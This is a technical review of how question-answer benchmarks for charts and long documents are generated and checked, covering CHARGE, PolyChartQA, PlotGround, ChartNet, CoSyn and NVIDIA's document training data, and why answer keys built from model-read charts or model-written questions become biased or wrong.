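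When Sahu and colleagues removed the search for connected passages, visual grounding fell from 0.41 to 0.21, so the search doesn't seem to be why questions avoid the charts. It may bring figures in, because it looks for, among other things, figures that a passage mentions but doesn't include. Grounding also fell without verification, so that step doesn't seem to filter out image questions either.

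The count of 84 is also hard to interpret without knowing how many passages contained a chart. MiRAGE starts from one passage at a time, so if only one passage in 13 contained a useful figure, a model with no bias toward text would start from a figure about 7.7% of the time. The reports contain many visual elements, but some may be irrelevant, such as portraits, logos and decorative photographs, as in the company presentations that Shu and colleagues searched.

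A chart can prompt a good question whose answer is in the text. *Multimodal QUD* (2026) studies the questions that readers of scientific papers have when they look at figures. Readers can answer some of them from the figure alone, but others require connecting something in the figure with an explanation in the text. An analyst who sees margins fall on a chart will want to know why, and the chart doesn't show the reason. If the question states that margins fell, it may score low on visual grounding even though the chart prompted it. A test made up only of such questions would still be a poor measure of whether a system can read values.

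### Choosing the source before writing the question

MiRAGE gives the model a mixture of material and lets it choose what to ask about. CHARGE, a program by Yang and colleagues, makes that choice before the model writes anything. It works on articles and charts from the Pew Research Center, which publishes opinion surveys.

CHARGE first collects separate facts from the text and the charts. GPT-4o extracts the facts from the text. For charts, an older program called ChartOCR reads the numbers, and GPT-4o uses them and the chart to write complete statements of one fact each, such as "33% of U.S. adults say they use TikTok".

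CHARGE then checks where each fact is available. It turns the fact into a question and has a model answer it once from the text and once from the chart. It keeps a chart fact only if

answer from the chart = fact, and answer from the text ≠ fact

Suppose the text says only that product B slightly outsold product A in 2021. CHARGE would keep the chart fact "B sold 37 in 2021", because the text doesn't give that number, but reject "B outsold A in 2021", because the text gives it too. Likewise, it keeps a fact from the text only if the chart doesn't give it. MiRAGE lacks this check and would accept either fact about B.

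In the last step, GPT-4o writes a question from one fact or two related ones. In one example, the chart shows that 33% of adults use TikTok, and according to the text, 62% of those users look for product reviews there. The resulting question is what share of all adults use TikTok for product reviews, and the answer is 0.33 × 0.62, or about 20%.

The table shows how many questions of each kind remained after human review.

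| Source of the facts | One fact | Two facts, same document | Two facts, different documents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 499 | 666 | 547 | 1,712 |
| Charts | 763 | 587 | 472 | 1,822 |
| Text and charts | – | 746 | 458 | 1,204 |

About 64% of the 4,738 questions generated with CHARGE use a chart, while 7.7% of the questions in MiRAGE's finance set were multimodal. A model working from documents can therefore produce a large share of chart questions. The comparison doesn't show that GPT-4o tends to use charts more than Gemini does, because the documents also differ and CHARGE selects the source of each fact by design.

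However, charts made the process more laborious. CHARGE started with 9,600 candidate questions, and reviewers removed 2,631 because of errors in the text or numbers extracted from the images. After they removed duplicates and applied further checks, about half of the candidates were left. The review took 12 annotators 34 working days. A company that wanted to generate questions from its own reports would need a similar review or a more reliable way to extract the values.

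The check compares a chart only with the text paired with it, so another part of the document could still contain the answer. And if the model reading the chart gets a bar wrong, its answer won't match the fact, and CHARGE will discard the fact even if it is correct. The surviving facts are therefore likely to be easy to read. Yang and colleagues' published examples mostly use charts that print their numbers, so they test finding and combining values more than measuring them.

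Combining two correct facts can also produce a wrong answer key. One published example asks what share of Hispanic women strongly prefer a Spanish-speaking doctor, then what share of the college graduates "among these women" have a primary care provider. The recorded answer is 73%, but on the chart that figure describes all Hispanic adults with a college degree. Both numbers come from the right charts, and the example still passed human review.

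Other programs also separate the types of question in advance. *SciMDR* (2026) extracts claims from scientific papers, matches them with evidence in the figures, and then uses different prompts for questions that need text, figures or both. Its text-only questions come from claims without direct visual evidence, which should reduce the overlap between the two sources.

*UniDoc-Bench* (Peng, Qin and colleagues, 2025) uses fixed quotas instead. Each of its eight fields, including finance, has 50 questions that need only text, 50 that need only an image, 50 that need both and 50 that need a table. GPT-4.1 wrote the questions from the text and images, and Gemini 2.5 Pro checked the answers and reclassified questions that had been assigned the wrong type.

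Quotas produce enough image questions, but not necessarily useful ones. Many first drafts resembled "How many logos are in Apple Inc.'s 2023 report?", which depends entirely on images but is of little interest to an analyst. Peng and colleagues filtered and rewrote such questions. When people then checked which evidence each question needed, the program's labels were right 84% of the time, so a question labelled as needing a chart may not need it.

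## How good are the questions models write from a chart?

Even when GPT-4.1 wrote questions from a chart without the surrounding text, it asked for values less often than a person did. A human check removed about half of its questions. Questions written from a chart's underlying data are more reliable because no one has to read the answers off the image.

### What GPT-4.1 asks about

Efat, Song and Tavanapong (2026), in *Beyond Single Plots*, asked GPT-4.1 to write questions about 534 multi-chart figures from computer science papers. Their benchmark, PolyChartQA, has three types of questions. Structural questions concern visible features such as colours and labels, data retrieval questions ask for particular values, and reasoning questions require comparing values or interpreting trends. The prompt asked for all three types and for roughly equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions.

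GPT-4.1 wrote 4,308 questions with answers. Efat checked them all by hand and removed 2,133 (49.5%). That figure includes questions that were unclear, mentioned a chart's position or came from the caption, so it isn't the rate of wrong answers. Efat wrote another 520 questions without a model, and the two co-authors checked them, dropping one and revising 98.

| | Written by GPT-4.1 | Written by a person |
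|---|---|---|
| Questions kept | 2,175 | 519 |
| Structural | 35% | 17% |
| Data retrieval | 14% | 27% |
| Reasoning | 51% | 56% |
| Easy | 56% | 56% |
| Medium | 40% | 32% |
| Hard | 5% | 11% |

Of the 2,175 GPT-4.1 questions that passed the check, 302 (14%) ask for data values, compared with 141 of the 519 human questions (27%). If GPT-4.1 made more mistakes when it had to read a value, the check would have removed a larger share of these questions, so GPT-4.1 may have written more of them than the table suggests. The human share also reflects the choices of one graduate student.

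A higher share of questions asked for a value when a language model wrote them from students' written analyses of their own charts, without seeing the charts (Hutchinson, Jianu and colleagues, 2025, *Chart Question Answering from Real-World Analytical Narratives*). An expert kept 205 of the 429 questions, and 68 of those (33%) ask for a value. People who analyse charts evidently mention values often, and a model will ask about those values if they are in the text.

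### Are model-written questions easier?

Efat and colleagues tested nine models on both sets of questions, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | GPT-4.1's questions | Human questions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 86.0 | 59.0 | 27.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 80.3 | 68.0 | 12.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 74.9 | 65.7 | 9.2 |
| Pixtral-12B | 63.8 | 50.7 | 13.1 |
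| ChartGemma | 28.3 | 18.1 | 10.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 27.5 | 20.6 | 6.9 |
| Llama-3.2 11B Vision | 17.9 | 17.2 | 0.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 11.7 | 11.6 | 0.1 |
| MatCha | 5.4 | 8.3 | −2.9 |

GPT-4.1 scored highest on its own questions but lowest of the three proprietary models on the human-written ones. The gap between its two scores stayed between 23 and 27 points whether GPT-4.1 or Gemini was the judge, so the choice of judge doesn't explain it.

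Differences in the mix of questions explain only part of the gap. On the human questions, proprietary models scored 21 to 35 points lower on data retrieval than on structural questions, with reasoning in between. If the human set had the same mix of types as GPT-4.1's, these models would score about 3 to 6 points higher on it. Matching the mix of difficulty levels would add 2 points at most. Together these differences could explain most of Claude's gap but less than a third of GPT-4.1's. The human questions may also be harder within each category.

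The check probably also favoured GPT-4.1. Efat removed its wrong answers, so the remaining questions were about charts that GPT-4.1 had read correctly at least once. The human questions didn't go through that filter. And if GPT-4.1 misread a chart slightly and Efat missed the error, GPT-4.1 could be marked right later for making the same mistake. GPT-4.1's gap is about 15 to 18 points larger than Gemini's and Claude's, most likely because it wrote the questions. Having Claude and Gemini write questions too would show whether each model does best on the questions it wrote.

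Data retrieval was also the hardest type for the proprietary models and Pixtral on GPT-4.1's questions, but the drop from structural questions was smaller, at 11 to 23 points. GPT-4.1's retrieval questions may ask for values that are easier to find. One question it labelled hard asks for the ratio at which two datasets reach their highest score. A model can probably answer that by finding each peak and reading the label below it, without measuring heights. One of the human questions asks for the difference between two scores on separate charts, which requires reading two values.

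Efat and colleagues also examined a third of the human-written questions that all nine models got wrong. Depending on the model, 21–26% of the errors involved following the wrong line, 15–26% misreading a value, and 15–21% using the wrong chart. The models therefore had at least as much trouble finding the right mark as measuring it, though questions that every model gets wrong may not be typical.

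In a separate test, the proprietary models scored 27 to 37 points lower when the chart they needed was part of a larger figure than when they saw it alone. This probably exaggerates the difficulty, because Efat and colleagues kept the questions the same in both cases by replacing phrases such as "the first chart" with "the chart", which could be ambiguous in a figure with several charts.

### How misreadings get into the answer key

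If a model writes an answer key by reading a chart, its reading errors become errors in the key. In a study by Singla and colleagues, for example, reviewers corrected 43% of the answers that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote from images alone.

Newer models would make fewer such errors, but still too many for a precise test. Zhang and colleagues tested sixteen models on PlotGround, and the best, GPT-5.6 Sol, read 87.5% of values to within 5% and 73.8% to within 2%. For Claude Opus 5, the figures were 77.1% and 60.2%.

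If GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the answer key for a test of single values and read them this accurately, about one answer in eight would be off by more than 5%. A model that read every chart perfectly would then score roughly 87.5%, while GPT-5.6 Sol could score 100% by repeating its own readings.

Questions that need two values are less reliable, even before the model subtracts one from the other. If its errors on the two values were independent, GPT-5.6 Sol would read both to within 5% only 77% of the time (0.875 × 0.875).

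Having several models vote on the answer key doesn't help if they make the same mistake. On the PlotGround chart with a bar at 4.99 and a last axis label of 4, eight of the sixteen models answered exactly 4 and only three answered 5. If one of the eight had written the answer key, the other seven would have been marked right and the three correct models would have been marked wrong. A vote among all sixteen would have produced the same key.

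People who check by eye can miss such errors too, so Zhang and colleagues' reviewers measured every target with WebPlotDigitizer and flagged any answer that differed from their measurement by more than 2%.

### Writing questions from the data

The alternative is to start with the numbers, calculate the answers and only then draw the chart. Suppose these are the sales behind the bar chart used in earlier sections:

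| | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product A | 28 | 33 | 35 |
| Product B | 19 | 31 | 37 |

1. A program calculates some answers: B sold 37 in 2021, B outsold A by 2 that year, B's sales rose by 18 from 2019 to 2021, and B was the bestseller in 2021. A model then writes a question for each answer.
2. The program draws the chart without printing the values. Someone checks that every bar is visible and that the legend doesn't cover anything.
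3. The test's author sets a margin of error that a careful reader could meet. Errors of one unit on each bar can swamp the difference of 2, so that question has to go. The same errors would turn the rise of 18 into 16 to 20, which is still informative.
4. Several models answer the questions without the chart. They will guess the bestseller about half the time, so that question goes too. They are unlikely to guess 37 or 18.
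5. People check a sample of the finished questions against the drawn charts. If they find 6 faults in a random sample of 100, the true rate is probably between 2% and 13%.

Two questions remain, one about B's sales in 2021 and one about their rise since 2019. If the chart comes from a company report, the fourth step should remove the chart but keep the report's text, as CHARGE's check does.

Another check is to change the data and ask the same question again, as in CHARTOGRAPHER. In *Learning More from Less* (2026), a model makes training examples in a similar way, by editing a chart's plotting code so that the correct answer changes (from 3.4 to 8.9 in one example) while the rest of the chart stays the same.

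PlotGround provides the best evidence that starting from data works on real charts. Its agent calculates each answer from the scientists' own data and rejects charts that print the values. People kept 1,119 of its 1,205 candidate questions (93%), whereas Efat kept about half of GPT-4.1's. Better answer keys don't explain all of that difference, because the two checks used different rules and PlotGround's agent had already discarded doubtful cases. The agent could reliably reconstruct the values in only 3,894 of the 22,541 chart panels it examined.

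In another PlotGround experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 answered 500 questions using the paper's text and either the figures or the source tables. It could run code in both cases. It got 90.0% right with the figures and 97.4% with the tables. Among the correct answers, the median error was 0.39% with the figures and 0.001% with the tables. A table therefore gives a more accurate answer key, even when a strong model can measure the chart with code.

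### Programs that write questions from code

When a program draws a chart, its code contains the exact values. *ChartVerse* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses such code to generate both charts and questions. A language model writes a script that calculates an answer from the chart's code, then turns the script into a question in a separate request. The model then answers the question from the code, and *ChartVerse* keeps the question only if this answer matches the script's result.

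A VLM next tries each question three times from the image, and the program drops questions that the VLM always gets right or always gets wrong. This removes trivial and faulty questions, but it could also remove good questions about values that the VLM can't read. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on the remaining questions averaged 64.1% across several chart benchmarks, slightly more than the 62.9% averaged by the 30-billion-parameter model that supplied its worked answers.

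Questions can be flawed even when a model has the chart's exact code. *ChartM³* (2025) reports that the code and the drawn image can disagree in complex charts, and that open models often make mistakes in comparisons and calculations. Its pipeline therefore has a VLM write questions from what is visible and runs code to calculate the answers. *Generating Statistical Charts with Validation-Driven LLM Workflows* (2026) made 1,500 charts from 74 datasets, and spot checks still found unreadable charts and ambiguous questions.

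The model that writes the questions also needs to distinguish numbers printed on the chart from those a reader must count, estimate or calculate. *START* (2025) gives it both the image and the code and has it make this distinction. A test of value reading could then keep only questions whose answers require an estimate.

### ChartNet and CoSyn

*ChartNet* (Kondic, Li and colleagues, 2026) used code to produce 1.5 million charts. A VLM first wrote code that approximately redrew 150,000 existing charts, and a language model rewrote that code repeatedly to create new ones. About 77% of the scripts ran. A VLM then flagged visual faults, such as overlapping text, in 36.5% of the images, and the program discarded those images.

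People who checked a sample found readability problems in 14.9% of the charts before this filter and still found them in 5.9% after it. If both figures describe the same mix of charts, about 70% of the discarded images were readable. Losing them is reasonable when new charts are easy to make.

ChartNet uses a language model to write its answer keys instead of running code to calculate them. Pixtral Large, a Mistral model, writes each question from the chart's image, code, data table and summary. It then drafts an answer and turns everything into a detailed description of the image. Another language model, gpt-oss-120b, writes the final answer from the question and that description, so a wrong value in the description will probably end up in the key.

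The questions also aren't mainly about reading values. Kondic and colleagues' prompt encourages comparisons, trends and anomalies and discourages "trivial lookups". Calling lookups trivial assumes that finding a value is easy because it takes little reasoning, but models have often done worse on data retrieval than on reasoning questions. One published question asks how the sum of two bars compares with a third bar and what this implies. The calculated ratio is about 91, but the final answer gives it as 90–100, and the question doesn't require anything more precise.

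Training on ChartNet's data tables improved value extraction more clearly. On ChartNet's test set, it raised a 2-billion-parameter Granite model from 53.8% to 70.3% and LLaVA-1.6-7B from 17.0% to 58.8%, while GPT-4o scored 46.7%. The test charts came from the same process as the training charts, and the two outside benchmarks covered summaries and code, not questions about values. It is therefore unclear how well these gains carry over to charts in real reports.

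*Scaling Text-Rich Image Understanding via Code-Guided Synthetic Multimodal Data Generation* (Yang, Patel and colleagues, 2025) describes CoSyn, a system that never shows the image to the model writing the questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet invents data and writes code to draw it, and GPT-4o mini writes questions, explanations and answers from the code. The dataset has 400,000 images, including 118,000 charts. GPT-4o mini can't misread a bar because it gets the number from the code, but it can still miscalculate or ask about something that isn't visible in the image.

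Yang and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model on ChartQA, where half the test questions come from people and half from an older language model.

| Training | Machine questions | Human questions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without CoSyn | 92.2% | 70.4% | 21.8 |
| With CoSyn | 93.4% | 79.1% | 14.2 |

Almost three quarters of ChartQA's training questions are machine-written. Without CoSyn, the model had learned to answer that style of question, which may help explain why it did much worse on questions written by people. Adding CoSyn's more varied synthetic questions helped mainly on the human-written ones. But ChartQA relies heavily on text printed on the charts, so this result shows better handling of people's questions more than better measurement of charted values.

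### NVIDIA's 11.4 million document questions

*Training a VLM to Understand Long Documents*, by Mulepati, Rintamaki and colleagues, reports that NVIDIA generated about 11.4 million question-answer pairs from real PDFs, which don't come with plotting code. NVIDIA used these pairs to train an early version of Nemotron-3-Nano-Omni, which at first answered "Unanswerable" to almost every question on a test of long documents. The table shows the model's scores on that test after each training stage.

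| Stage | Chart questions | Unanswerable questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 23.7% | 25.2% | 26.3% |
| Questions from page text | 30.1% | 13.4% | 27.7% |
| Questions from page images | 30.4% | 57.7% | 37.0% |
| Stronger question writer, new prompts | 35.3% | 53.7% | 39.1% |
| Questions about whole documents | 45.9% | 56.4% | 53.2% |
| Better reasoning examples, filtering | 44.7% | 57.2% | 55.7% |
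| Reinforcement learning | 50.9% | 62.9% | 59.0% |

At the third stage, the model mainly got better at recognizing questions that had no answer. Its chart score barely changed from the previous stage, and its table score fell from 26.3% to 23.9%. These results don't support Mulepati and colleagues' claim that the model was learning to read charts and tables at this stage. Its chart score rose later, when a stronger model wrote the questions and when the questions began to cover whole documents. Other parts of the training changed too, so the effect of each change is uncertain.

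The team first tried to focus on figures by marking regions of each page and telling the question writer to ask only about those, but its questions strayed outside them. Many of the regions also contained logos or decoration, which led to poor questions. The team then had a small VLM sort whole pages by content. It found nothing suitable for visual questions on 72% of the 8.2 million pages from web PDFs, and charts of quantities on only about 7%. That 7% is close to the share of multimodal questions in MiRAGE's finance set.

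Some company filings were so long that the team had to shrink the page images to fit them all into the model's input. This hurt training until the team limited the number of pages and allowed longer inputs. Requiring answers in a fixed data format also caused problems, because the question-writing model reasoned about the format instead of the document.

VLMs wrote the answers from the page images, so chart misreadings could enter the answer key. Mulepati and colleagues found that a model missed faults when it judged questions written by a model from its own family. They switched to a strong VLM from another family as the judge, and it removed about 10% of the questions. That helps with faults particular to one family, but not with mistakes most models share, such as rounding to the nearest tick.

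The team discouraged guessing inexpensively by swapping the images in existing examples so that the questions no longer matched, and making "unanswerable" the correct response. When these examples made up 5–7% of the reinforcement learning data, the model invented fewer answers and also did better on answerable questions. The team suggests that the examples forced the model to check the image instead of guessing from the question.

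### What charts drawn from code leave out

Synthetic charts tend to be simpler than real ones, partly because programs filter out more of the complicated ones. In ChartNet, code for complicated charts failed more often, and some chart types had more visual faults, so fewer of these charts were kept. Yang and colleagues also warn that synthetic data may not capture the full complexity of real data. A model that scores well on synthetic charts may therefore do less well on the small two-axis charts in company reports.

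Code can also contain more detail than the image shows. Each pixel row in the example covers about 0.17 units, so if the exact value were 37.42, the bar would end between two rows and no reader could be sure of the second decimal place. The answer key should still be exact, but the margin of error should reflect what is visible.

Real charts sometimes disagree with their underlying data, as in the eight figures left out of PlotGround. GPT-5.6 Sol's reading matched the figure every time. Someone therefore needs to check the answer key against the chart, even when the key comes from the original numbers.

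A company testing a system on its own reports can avoid most of these problems, because it usually has the spreadsheets behind its charts. It can keep the charts as published, calculate the answers from the spreadsheets, and measure a sample of the charts to check that they match the answers.
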